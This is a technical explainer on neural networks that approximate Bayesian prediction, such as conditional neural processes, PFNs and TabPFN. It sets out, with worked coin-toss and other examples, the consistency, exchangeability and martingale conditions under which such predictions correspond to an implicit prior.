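# Neural networks that approximate Bayesian prediction without an explicit prior

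## Bayesian prediction and the networks that imitate it

Bayesian prediction is a method of forecasting from limited data. The forecaster starts with a probability distribution over possible explanations of the data, updates it using the observations, and then averages their forecasts, giving more weight to the more likely explanations. Since 2018, researchers have trained neural networks that produce similar forecasts. Such a network takes a small data set as input and returns a probability distribution for a new outcome in one pass, without an explicit starting distribution or any step that applies Bayes' rule.

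People who build or use such a network want to know how far its predictions can replace Bayesian ones, because Bayesian predictions are consistent with one another and do not depend on the order in which evidence arrives. No other forecaster does better on average over problems drawn from the prior. A network that looks Bayesian only on the problems it was tested on may have none of these properties.

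### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. What is the probability of heads on the next toss? Call the coin's own probability of heads r. Nobody knows r, so a Bayesian describes it with a *prior*, a probability distribution held before any data arrive. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses for a given r. For one particular sequence with seven heads and three tails it is r⁷(1 − r)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it adds up to one:

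p(r | data) = p(data | r) p(r) / ∫ p(data | r) p(r) dr

The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over r after seeing the data. Here it peaks at 0.7. The Bayesian forecasts the next toss by averaging r over the whole posterior, rather than using the peak. The resulting forecast, called the *posterior predictive distribution*, gives heads a probability of 8/12 (about 0.667) and tails 4/12.

With h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), which Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It works as though the forecaster had seen one head and one tail before the experiment began. A different prior gives a different forecast. Someone who has handled a lot of coins might hold a prior equivalent to having seen fifty heads and fifty tails, and would then put the probability of heads on the next toss at 57/110, about 0.518, on the same evidence.

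For an unknown θ of any kind, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the posterior predictive distribution of a new outcome y* after data y as

p(y* | y) = ∫ p(y* | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

The formula assumes that if we knew θ, past outcomes would not help us further in predicting the new one. Its prediction reflects both the randomness that would remain even if we knew θ and our uncertainty about θ, which typically shrinks as data accumulate.

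A pocket calculator programmed with (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses, gives the same predictions after every toss as a Bayesian with a uniform prior, although it contains no prior and performs no integral. Someone could even have found the formula by trial and error on thousands of coins. The networks are much more elaborate rules of this kind, and it is much harder to tell whether a prior underlies their predictions.

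### Uncertainty about a whole function

Most prediction problems concern a quantity that varies with some input, as temperature varies with place. The unknown is then an entire function, so the prior has to be a probability distribution over functions, called a stochastic process. The standard example is the *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities). The modeller specifies a Gaussian process by choosing a mean function, often zero, and a covariance function, or *kernel*, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together.

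Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, work through a small case. A signal has known values at times 0, 1 and 2.5, and the task is to predict its value at time 2. Their kernel is exp(−(t − t′)²), so the values at times 2 and 2.5 have covariance 0.779, while those at times 2 and 0 have only 0.018. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the three observations gives a Gaussian forecast with mean

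−0.104 y(0) + 0.328 y(1) + 0.744 y(2.5)

and variance 0.30, down from 1 before any data. If the three readings were 0, 1 and 2, the forecast would centre on about 1.82. The nearest observation counts for most, as one would hope. The logic is the same as with the coin, except that the average now runs over functions, and the Gaussian assumption lets us compute it exactly.

Exact prediction becomes slow on large datasets. With n noisy observations y, the exact mean is K*(K + σ²I)⁻¹y. Here K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the observations, K* holds their covariances with the new points, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. Inverting a general n × n matrix takes a number of steps proportional to n³, so doubling the data makes the inversion take eight times as long. Memory use grows with n².

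This computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, replaced the inversion with iterative solvers and handled data sets of up to five million examples. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes*, achieved exact inference with training computation of order n log²n, but only by building a special covariance. Cubic scaling still applies to an arbitrary kernel with a direct solver. Gaussian processes with Gaussian noise are also the easy case. For most other priors the integral has no closed form, and the usual methods have to start afresh on every data set. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many samples from the posterior, which is accurate but can be very slow. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and is somewhat less accurate.

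The other difficulty is choosing the prior, and faster computers don't help with that. The squared exponential, a popular kernel, assumes that functions are infinitely smooth, which Waxman and colleagues note is often too restrictive. A kernel for photographs of faces is also hard to choose. One that depends only on the distance between pixels can express that neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, but not that the left half of a face resembles the right.

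Simeone and Romano (2025) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that, in practice, people often settle for a prior that keeps the algebra tractable. Experts may know a lot and still struggle to express it as a prior. *PriorWeaver* (2025), a paper on software for eliciting priors, gives the example of an analyst who knows how education relates to income. Existing tools often have users enter probabilities and leave out such relations between variables.

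### A network that takes a data set as its input

In ordinary supervised learning, a network's weights are fitted to a data set, and the trained network maps one input to one prediction. Bruinsma (2024), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, illustrates the alternative with a birdwatcher who has five photographs of a new species of lovebird. These are far too few to train a classifier from scratch, but a network could train on many other small recognition problems, each with its own handful of examples, and learn how to use so few. The network then takes the five photographs as input, along with the picture to be classified, and its weights stay fixed.

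The network is given observed input-output pairs, called the *context set*, and must predict the outputs at other inputs, called the *target set*. It is trained on many data sets, or tasks, each split into a context set and some targets with known answers. Training takes all the heavy computation, and a new data set afterwards needs only a pass through the network. This is called *amortised inference* because many later uses share the computation spent on training. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this speed has made the approach popular even for problems that conventional methods could handle. Training a network may not be worth the computation if it will be used on only one data set.

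A network of this type has to accept a context of any size, and shuffling the context should not change the answer. The *conditional neural process* (CNP), which Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced, meets both demands in three steps:

1. **Encode.** A small network h turns each context pair into a list of numbers, its code: rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. **Average.** The mean of the codes, r = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, summarises the whole context. It has the same length for any n and ignores order.
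3. **Decode.** A second network g takes r and one target input x and outputs the parameters of a distribution, for instance the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

In the experiments on curves, the code had 128 numbers, the encoder had three layers and the decoder had five. Predicting m targets from n context points takes a number of steps proportional to n + m, compared with (n + m)³ for the exact Gaussian process. Adding a new observation only requires updating the running average.

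A plain conditional neural process (CNP) averages its encodings of the observations, which can discard the sample size. Seven heads in ten coin tosses and seventy in a hundred produce the same average, whatever the encoder, so the decoder must return the same forecast for both. Laplace's formula gives 8/12, about 0.667, for ten tosses and 71/102, about 0.696, for a hundred. A plain CNP therefore cannot match even this simple Bayesian rule at both sample sizes unless it also receives the number of tosses as an input.

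Training consists of drawing a function, showing the network a random number of its points and scoring the forecasts. The score is the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 8/12 for heads has a log loss of 0.405 if heads comes up and 1.099 if tails does.

Two further measures compare one distribution with another. The *KL divergence* from a reference distribution p to a forecast q is the extra log loss, averaged over outcomes drawn from p, from forecasting with q instead of p. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. If the reference is the Bayesian's 8/12 and the forecast is the raw frequency 0.7, the KL divergence is about 0.0026 and the total variation distance is about 0.033. KL divergence penalizes misplaced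 certainty much more heavily than total variation distance does, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that p considers possible.

Garnelo and colleagues first tested the CNP on curves drawn from a Gaussian process with known settings, so they could compare its forecasts with the exact Bayesian forecast, the best possible. The CNP's forecasts were less smooth than the exact ones but came closer to them as the context grew. This comparison rests on plotted examples, so it shows little more than rough similarity.

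They then treated photographs of celebrities as functions from pixel position to colour and used the network to fill in the rest of an image from some of its pixels. Given ten random pixels, the CNP had a mean squared error of 0.039, against 0.247 for a Gaussian process. Given a thousand, the Gaussian process had the lower error, 0.001 against 0.009. The network had evidently learned something about faces that, like a good prior, helps most when data are scarce.

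### The question as it stood in 2018

Garnelo and colleagues acknowledged that CNPs do not carry out Bayesian inference and that a CNP's predictions for different context sets need not be consistent with any single prior process, since the training procedure does not guarantee consistency. They accepted this loss in return for flexibility and speed. They also saw a benefit in learning prior knowledge from data instead of specifying it in a formula, since such a formula is only meant to summarize experience. A companion paper, *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), described the same trade-off and put the word "priors" in quotation marks.

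In the coin example, suppose a CNP has learned to assign heads a probability of 8/12 after seven heads in ten tosses. It predicts each target separately, so it gives two heads in the next two tosses a probability of 8/12 × 8/12, or 0.444. A Bayesian would give 8/12 × 9/13, or 0.462, because a head on the first toss would be further evidence that the coin favours heads. Adding that first head to the CNP's context will generally change its forecast for the second toss too, even though its joint forecast treated the two tosses as independent.

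Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, proved that for CNPs with bounded codes, suitably smooth decoders and a lower bound on the predicted variance, the KL divergence between the forecasts before and after adding one context point shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of context points. This divergence can be substantial with fewer than ten points. A small divergence does not show that the forecasts are close to those of any particular Bayesian, because a forecaster that hardly reacts to new evidence would also produce one.

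The word "consistent" has two meanings here. Garnelo and colleagues use it for predictions that agree with one another, as predictions from a single prior would. Statisticians also use it for convergence to the truth as data accumulate, or *frequentist consistency*, as Simeone and Romano do when they describe a posterior converging on the best parameter value. Neither property implies the other. Forecasting with the raw frequency h/n converges to the right answer for any coin, but after a single head it gives heads a probability of 1, which no prior that allows for coins that can land either way would do. A Bayesian whose prior rules out every r above one half makes forecasts that agree perfectly with one another but never reach 0.7, however many times the coin is tossed.

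The importance of the 2018 question depends on where the training tasks come from. When the prior is a formula, as with the Gaussian process curves, one can compute the correct forecast and measure how far the network's forecast is from it.

Sometimes the prior exists only as a program that generates data sets. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) presents software for amortised Bayesian inference that needs only the ability to simulate from a model and never evaluates the prior or the likelihood. Simulation is also sufficient for *prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), which Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. PFNs are transformers trained on synthetic data sets from a chosen prior. They output the posterior predictive distribution directly, whereas earlier simulation-based methods mostly estimated the posterior over parameters. The prior determines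 a correct predictive distribution even when nobody can calculate it, but direct checks of how closely PFNs match it were scarce until recently. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared PFNs with a long MCMC run, using a prior chosen to make the comparison possible. They found a very good match, with the remaining errors mostly in situations that were rare in training.

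Sometimes nobody chose a prior. The CNP was trained on a collection of celebrity photographs, which is not obviously a belief about faces. A Bayesian whose prior was "pick one of the training photographs at random" would give every new face probability zero, whereas the CNP was useful because it could handle faces outside its training set. If some other prior would reproduce the CNP's forecasts, it is an *implicit prior*, one that nobody wrote down and that can only be inferred from the forecasts.

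## When a set of predictions comes from one prior

A single forecast can't show whether a predictor is Bayesian. If a network gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss, many priors would give 0.6 too. Inconsistencies can only appear among several forecasts, some for different targets and some for different context sets. Probability theory has exact conditions for such forecasts to be consistent with one another. Most of these conditions are decades older than neural processes, and they apply to any predictor that returns probabilities, regardless of how it works internally.

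### Several questions about one context set

Give a network a day's temperature readings as context and ask about noon and six o'clock together. It returns a joint distribution over the two temperatures. As Bruinsma points out in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, the user now has more than one way to get a forecast for noon: keep the noon part of the joint forecast and discard the rest, or ask about noon alone. The user could also list six o'clock first and then swap the answer round. Nothing guarantees that these routes agree. A network has *target consistency* if they always do, for any fixed context set D. Reordering the targets then merely reorders the forecast, and averaging over an unwanted target (*marginalising* it out) gives the same forecast as never asking about it:

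∫ p(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂, D) dy₂ = p(y₁ | x₁, D)

These are the two requirements of Kolmogorov's extension theorem. If the joint distributions for all finite lists of inputs satisfy both, then there is a stochastic process whose values at any finite list of inputs have those distributions. The theorem's only other conditions are mild technical ones that ordinary numerical outcomes meet. So a target-consistent network with a given context set describes a single random function, even though it only ever makes predictions at finitely many inputs.

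A CNP has target consistency automatically, because it forecasts each target separately.

However, the theorem covers only one context set at a time, so each context set can yield a valid process even if the processes are unrelated. Suppose a coin predictor uses the uniform prior whenever it has seen an even number of tosses, and otherwise uses a prior worth fifty heads and fifty tails. Every joint forecast it makes follows from one of these two priors by Bayesian updating. After seven heads in ten tosses, it gives heads a probability of 8/12. If the next toss lands heads, its probability of another head falls to 58/111, about 0.52, whereas a predictor that always used the uniform prior would have raised it to 9/13, about 0.69.

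### Adding a point to the context

*Context consistency* links them. Take the network's joint forecast for two targets, suppose that the first outcome turns out to be y₁, and condition the joint forecast on it. The result should match what the network returns when the user adds (x₁, y₁) to the context and runs it again:

p(y₂ | x₂, D ∪ {(x₁, y₁)}) = p(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂, D) / p(y₁ | x₁, D)

Young lists this among Kolmogorov's conditions, but the theorem does not involve a change of context. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (Hamad and Rosenbaum, 2025) treats it as an additional requirement, which is safer.

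A network with both kinds of consistency must be doing Bayesian inference. Bruinsma reaches this conclusion by starting from a network that has seen no data:

1. Give the network an empty context set and ask about any targets. By target consistency and Kolmogorov's theorem, all its answers describe one stochastic process. Call it f.
2. Take any data set, with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, and any new input x*. Keep the context empty and ask for the joint forecast at x₁, …, xₙ and x*. The answer is the joint distribution of f at those inputs.
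3. Now put the data set into the context and ask about x* alone. By context consistency, the answer equals the joint forecast from step 2 conditioned on the outcomes y₁, …, yₙ.
4. Conditioning f on observed values is what a Bayesian with prior f would do. The data set was arbitrary, so every forecast is the posterior predictive distribution under f.

Bruinsma reasonably finds this surprising, since the starting point was only a map from data sets to forecasts, with no prior in its definition, and two consistency requirements were enough to produce one. The implicit prior is whatever the network predicts when it has no data. Exact Bayesian inference usually requires too much computation to be practical, so the argument also suggests why nearly all neural processes give up context consistency.

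The argument does not cover data sets to which f gives zero probability density. Conditioning on such a data set has no definite meaning, so the network's predictions can be anything. This matters for data unlike anything the prior allows for.

The network must also accept an empty context. A plain CNP has no codes to average in that case, so someone has to decide what it should predict. There may be no suitable choice. *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models* (Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini, 2000) gives an example from textbooks on count data, such as the number of calls arriving in an hour. The textbooks describe the counts by a Poisson distribution and give its unknown average θ a "prior" density proportional to 1/√θ. The area under that curve is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. After a single observation, the formula still gives valid forecasts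 that agree with one another. For a forecast of the first count to agree with them too, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, ... calls would have to be in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 3/8 : 5/16 : .... Those terms add up to infinity, so no such forecast exists, and no prior can produce the later ones.

Young notes that a CNP can be context consistent only if it ignores all new evidence, because its joint predictions treat the targets as independent.

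A user can also build a joint forecast through *autoregressive prediction*, instead of using the network's joint forecast directly. The user asks for a single target, adds the outcome to the context, asks for the next target, and multiplies the probabilities. This method uses only the network's one-step forecasts, so the conditions for the joint forecasts to come from one prior must be conditions on the one-step forecasts.

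### Predicting one outcome at a time

Suppose a forecaster states a probability for the first toss of a coin, then a rule for the second toss given the first, and so on indefinitely. By a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea, any such list of rules defines exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences. *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior* (2021) builds on this theorem to let forecasters choose their rules directly. Every one-step forecaster is coherent in this broad sense, however arbitrary the rules, because the probability of each finite sequence can be computed in only one way, by multiplying the one-step probabilities.

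With repeated tosses of the same coin we usually want more. The order of the results carries no information, so any two sequences with the same number of heads should have the same probability. A sequence with this property is *exchangeable*. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite sequence of tosses is exchangeable if and only if there is a prior π over the coin's probability of heads r such that, for every particular sequence with h heads in n tosses,

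P(sequence) = ∫ rʰ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʰ dπ(r)

For outcomes other than heads and tails, an unknown distribution over outcomes takes the place of r. The implicit prior is the forecaster's distribution for the long-run frequency, and if the forecasts are exchangeable, they determine it completely. According to *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022), choosing a prior is then equivalent to choosing the one-step rules, though choosing the rules may be just as hard.

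Exchangeability describes how the forecaster uses information. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, warn against reading the theorem as a description of the physical process that generates the data. For example, if someone draws balls with replacement from an urn of unknown composition, the composition is fixed and nobody picked it at random from a prior.

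The theorem also requires the sequence to be infinite. If an urn holds one white and one black ball and both are drawn without replacement, white-black and black-white each have probability one half. The pair is therefore exchangeable, but no prior over r, the chance of white, gives these probabilities. Two whites have probability zero, which requires r to be 0, but two blacks also have probability zero, which requires r to be 1. Real networks accept a limited number of points, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to an idealised network without that limit.

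How can one recognise exchangeability from the one-step forecasts alone? Fortini and colleagues proved that two conditions are necessary and sufficient, generalising a result of de Finetti for two outcomes:

- **Indifference to past order.** Shuffling the observations so far leaves the next forecast unchanged.
- **Swap symmetry.** Whatever the past, the forecaster gives "A next, then B" the same probability as "B next, then A".

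The proof treats any reordering of a sequence as a series of swaps between neighbours. Swap symmetry lets us exchange two neighbouring outcomes without changing the probability of the sequence up to and including them, and indifference to past order ensures that the later forecasts stay the same.

Similar reasoning works when each outcome y comes with an input x, as in a neural process. Swap symmetry then means that forecasting y₁ at x₁ and then y₂ at x₂ gives the same joint distribution as forecasting them in the opposite order. If both conditions hold, autoregressive forecasts have target consistency, because the user can move any unwanted target to the end of the list and drop it. They also have context consistency, because each forecast in the chain conditions on the outcomes before it. Bruinsma's argument therefore applies, and all the forecasts come from one prior over functions.

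Neither condition implies the other. Fortini and colleagues give an example that amounts to letting the first toss determine all later forecasts. Heads has probability 0.5 on the first toss. If that toss lands heads, heads has probability 0.7 on every later toss, and if it lands tails, 0.3. Swap symmetry holds throughout, because head-tail and tail-head each have probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on the first two tosses, and after the first toss all forecasts are the same, so order can't matter. But the forecast for heads is 0.7 after head-tail and 0.3 after tail-head.

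### An order-blind rule that no prior produces

The reverse failure matters more for neural networks, because it is easy to build a network that ignores the order of past observations. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) finds that the transformers designed for this purpose aim for that property, and points out that it is not enough.

Here is a cautious-looking rule for a coin. Take the frequency of heads so far and move it halfway towards one half:

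probability of heads = 0.5 + (frequency − 0.5)/2

Before any tosses, say 0.5. The rule ignores order, since it depends only on the frequency. Now suppose the first toss lands heads. The frequency is 1 and the forecast is 0.75. After a second head it would still be 0.75, and after a tail it would be 0.5. So, given the first head, the next two tosses have these probabilities:

- head then tail: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875
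- tail then head: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

A prior would make these two probabilities equal, so no prior produces the rule. With no data, both orders have probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so testing the rule only on an empty context would not reveal the violation.

The halfway rule fails because it gives the observed frequency a weight of one half at every sample size. Fortini and Petrone cite a theorem of Diaconis and Ylvisaker that if a Bayesian's forecast for a coin is a linear function of the observed frequency at every sample size, the prior must be a Beta distribution. A Beta prior acts like s imaginary earlier tosses, so after n real tosses the weight on the observed frequency is n/(n + s), which grows with n. With half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail, the forecast after one head is 1.5/2 = 0.75, the same as under the halfway rule, but after two heads it rises to 2.5/3, about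 0.83. The probability of head-tail is then 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.125, which removes the conflict.

Laplace's rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2), passes both checks. It depends only on the counts, so the order of past tosses does not matter. After seven heads in ten tosses, head-tail has probability 8/12 × 4/13 and tail-head has probability 4/12 × 8/13. Both equal 32/156, about 0.205. The two orders are equally probable for any counts, so de Finetti's theorem guarantees that the rule's predictions come from a prior, in this case the uniform prior.

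### The martingale property

Checking swap symmetry means comparing pairs of outcomes. A simpler check asks whether the forecaster can predict its own change of mind. A predictor has the *martingale property* if the average of its next forecast, taken over what it expects to see in the meantime, equals its current forecast. Writing Pₙ(A) for the probability of A after n observations,

E[Pₙ₊₁(A) | first n observations] = Pₙ(A)

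*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives an equivalent definition, in which the forecast for the next outcome is also the forecast for any later one.

The halfway rule fails after one head because its current prediction is 0.75, but its expected prediction after the next toss is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.6875. Under Laplace's rule, the prediction after seven heads in ten tosses is 8/12, and the expected prediction after the next toss is the same, since 8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 104/156 = 8/12.

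Every exchangeable forecaster has the martingale property, because the property follows from swap symmetry when B stands for "anything at all". One clear violation therefore rules out every prior, but a forecaster can have the property without having a prior. For example, the rule that depends only on the first toss starts at 0.5 and then stays at 0.7 or 0.3. It has the martingale property at every step, because the average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5 and the prediction doesn't change after the first toss. But no prior produces these predictions, because they depend on the order of past tosses.

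With two possible outcomes, the martingale equation and swap symmetry are the same equation rearranged, so the halfway rule violates both by 0.0625. With three outcomes, the martingale equation can hold while swap symmetry fails. Suppose red, green and blue each have probability 1/3 on the first draw. For the second draw, the forecaster gives probability 0.4 to a repeat, 0.4 to the next colour in the cycle red-green-blue-red, and 0.2 to the remaining colour. Averaged over the first draw, each colour still has probability 1/3 on the second, so the martingale equation holds at this step. Swap symmetry fails because red then green has probability 0.133, while green then red has probability 0.067.

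The property is useful even when exchangeability fails. Fortini and Petrone explain that a forecaster whose predictions have it expects those predictions and the observed frequencies to converge to the same limit. They also explain that observations far in the future are approximately exchangeable, so the forecaster becomes Bayesian in the long run.

Small violations can add up. After seven heads in ten tosses, the halfway rule gives heads a probability of 0.6, but under its own probabilities, its expected forecast one toss later is 0.5955. That gap is small, but if the rule is used to simulate a thousand further tosses, its average forecast drifts down to about 0.51. If the simulation continues, the frequency of heads always settles at one half, whatever the original data were. A Bayesian who was that sure of the long-run frequency would have forecast 0.5 from the beginning.

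### Conditional predictions that share no joint distribution

Statisticians met a related problem long before anyone trained a network on it. Suppose we have the distribution of X for each value of Y, and the distribution of Y for each value of X. Is there any joint distribution that has both as its conditionals? Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, set out the answer, which they trace to a 1989 paper by Arnold and Press. Write a(x, y) for the proposed probability of x given y, and b(x, y) for that of y given x. The two are *compatible* if and only if they are zero in the same places and, everywhere else,

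a(x, y) / b(x, y) = u(x) v(y)

for some functions u and v, where u has a finite total. The reason is simple. Both conditionals come from dividing the same joint probability, once by the probability of y and once by the probability of x. In the ratio the joint probability cancels, and what remains is a function of x times a function of y. The requirement of a finite total rules out cases like the Poisson example, where everything fits except that the probabilities add up to infinity.

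A network that predicts fever from infection and infection from fever might give fever a probability of 0.8 with infection and 0.2 without, and infection a probability of 0.6 with fever and 0.2 without. Each number looks plausible alone, but no population of patients could have all four. For a two-by-two table, the condition on the ratio means that both conditionals must have the same odds ratio. Here the odds of fever are 16 times higher with infection than without, while the odds of infection are only 6 times higher with fever than without. If the other three probabilities stayed the same, the probability of infection without fever would have to drop from 0.2 to about 0.086 to make the conditionals compatible.

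People may not notice that the conditionals they simulate from are incompatible. Gibbs sampling, a standard method, draws X given Y, then Y given X, and repeats. Arnold and colleagues warn that with incompatible conditionals, the resulting joint distribution depends on which variable one starts with. In the example, the share of simulated patients with both fever and infection settles at 0.295 if one records each pair just after drawing fever, and at 0.253 if one records it just after drawing infection.

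The same problem arises for tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that predict one column of a new table from its other columns. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, define two checks. *Factorization consistency* requires that predicting A and then B gives the same joint distribution as predicting B and then A. *Marginalization consistency* requires that the direct forecast for A matches the forecast from averaging over B. They prove that factorization consistency implies marginalization consistency, and that the converse is false. The fever example shows how the converse fails. Suppose the network's direct forecasts are 0.368 for infection and 0.421 for fever, and averaging over the other variable gives the same figure in each case. The joint probability of having both is still 0.295 in one order and 0.253 in the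 other.

These checks compare a model with the true distribution more than with a prior. To forecast fever without knowing about infection, the user of such a network has to remove the infection column from the whole table, including the rows with known answers, so forecasts with and without that column rest on different data. The true distribution passes anyway because it doesn't depend on the table, but an exact Bayesian predictor given only a few rows might fail.

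### What incoherence costs

*The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) restates de Finetti's classic argument for coherence, which is that a forecaster's beliefs should form a probability distribution. Otherwise, someone can arrange a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose the forecaster money.

For example, a coin has landed heads once, and a forecaster buys and sells tickets at prices set by the halfway rule, applying it to the later tosses in whatever order a customer asks about them. One ticket pays £100 if toss two is a head and toss three is a tail. If the customer asks about toss two first, the rule gives 0.75 for a head and then 0.25 for a tail, so the ticket costs £18.75. If the customer asks about toss three first, the rule gives 0.25 for a tail and then, with that tail in the context, 0.5 for a head at toss two, so the ticket costs £12.50. The customer can buy at £12.50, sell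 at £18.75 and keep £6.25 however the coin lands.

The loss depends on the freedom to choose the order. If the tosses arrive one by one and every forecast follows that order, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem guarantees that the forecasts come from a single distribution, so this trick fails. But neural processes are often used on data with no natural order, such as pixels or the rows of a table.

Contradictory forecasts can make a decision arbitrary even when no bettor is there to exploit them. Falck and colleagues describe a headache drug trial with 100 patients, paused after 50. The company has a model simulate the remaining patients many times, and continues the trial if the new drug does well enough on average. The order of the patients has no meaning, but if the model isn't exchangeable, its forecast for patient 51 may depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last. The decision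 to continue the trial may then depend on that order too. The martingale property allows a clean separation between uncertainty that more data would remove and uncertainty that would remain. If the model violates it, the company can't make that separation and would struggle to judge how much it could learn from 50 more patients.

Disagreement between the two orders also limits accuracy. Klötergens and colleagues prove that the squared total variation distance between the joint forecasts from the two orders is at most the sum of their KL divergences from the truth. In the fever example the distance is 0.084, so whatever the true distribution is, the average log losses of the two orders exceed the lowest possible by at least 0.0071 in total. This guaranteed excess is small, but the actual excess could be much larger. Someone who needs only one forecast from one context set, and never combines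 it with another, can reasonably judge it by accuracy alone.

### Coherent and still wrong

A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, whatever the earlier results, passes every check in this section, as does the Bayesian who ruled out every r above one half. The constant forecasts come from a prior that puts all its probability on the coin being fair. Fortini and Petrone mention this kind of rule as the extreme case, in which the forecasts converge immediately and the forecaster learns nothing.

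Coherent forecasters also cannot find such a fault by consulting their own beliefs. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 30 per cent of the events given a probability of 30 per cent happen in the long run. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian always expects to be well calibrated. He considered this result destructive for the theory of coherence. The forecaster who always gives 0.5 is certain in advance that half the tosses will land heads in the long run. If 700 of the first 1,000 land heads, the forecasts were badly wrong even though they were consistent with one another.

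On a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, that forecaster's average log loss stays at 0.693 per toss. The halfway rule, which no prior produces, settles at a forecast of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.632, compared with a best possible loss of 0.611.

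## Choosing training tasks that carry the prior knowledge

The builder of a CNP chooses its prior implicitly, by choosing the tasks to train it on. Garnelo and colleagues showed this with two sets of training curves. In the first, every curve came from a Gaussian process with the same kernel settings, so the exact Bayesian forecast set the upper limit on accuracy. In the second, each curve switched at a random point from one kernel setting to another. An ordinary Gaussian process has a single kernel, so its user would have to add an unknown switching point to the model and average over it. Garnelo and colleagues changed only the training curves, not the network. They judged the forecasts about as good as before, though this time they had no exact answer to compare them with.

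Those curves came from a simulator. Builders can also collect real data sets, fit an explicit prior to many data sets, or build some of their knowledge into the network's design.

### Writing a simulator

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) gets all its training data from a program. Each run of the program draws a random explanation and generates a data set from it. For the coin, the program would draw r at random between 0 and 1 and then toss a coin with that r. Training works as it does for a CNP, and pushes the forecasts towards those of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution the program draws explanations from.

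*Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of such programs. One draws the weights of a small neural network at random and uses that network to turn random inputs into outputs. Another draws the settings of a Gaussian process and then draws a curve from that process, so the trained PFN averages over settings that a user would otherwise have to choose. A third imitates the learning curves of machine learning models, which tend to follow a few typical shapes.

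The builder has to know enough to write a program whose output resembles the real data, but doesn't need a formula for the prior or the likelihood. For example, if we want to model data with a neural network but don't know how many layers it should have, a simulator can pick the number at random before drawing the weights. MCMC needs special techniques to move between networks of different sizes.

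TabPFN, a PFN for tables, uses a much richer program. Its training tables come from random *structural causal models*. Such a model is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with a rule for computing each variable from its causes and some noise. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give a small example with three variables:

x = u₁, t = x² + 1 + u₂, y = t − x + u₃

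If the noise terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ are 1, 0.5 and −0.2, then x is 1, t is 2.5 and y is 1.3, which gives one row of a table. Each further row uses new noise, and a table has a few hundred rows. TabPFN's generator draws a new graph and new rules for every table. It picks the target and the other columns from random places in the graph, so the target can be a cause or an effect of the other columns. TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic data sets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026).

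The first version mixed these causal models with random neural networks. *ICLAD* (2026), which adapts the method to anomaly detection, keeps only the causal models because they had been enough for strong results in earlier tests.

The company Prior Labs develops TabPFN. Its technical report on the version released in May 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), breaks the generator into five steps:

1. Draw the overall properties of the table, such as the number of rows and columns.
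2. Draw a causal graph, and independent noise for each variable in it.
3. Fill in the variables that have no causes, then work along the arrows, combining the values of each variable's causes through randomly chosen functions.
4. Choose which variables become the columns and which one becomes the target.
5. Post-process the finished table.

The steps have stayed much the same while the range of tables has grown. TabPFN-3.5 came out on 14 September 2026.

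| Release | Largest tables (rows × columns) | Kinds of data newly covered |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 × 100 | Clean numerical columns |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 × 500 | Categories, missing values, outliers |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 × 2,000 | A broader mix of synthetic tables |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 × 200, or 100,000 × 2,000 | Rows ordered in time, spatial patterns, rapid oscillations, up to 160 classes, extrapolation |
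| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 × 6,000 | Categories with very many values, very wide tables, test rows from a new group |
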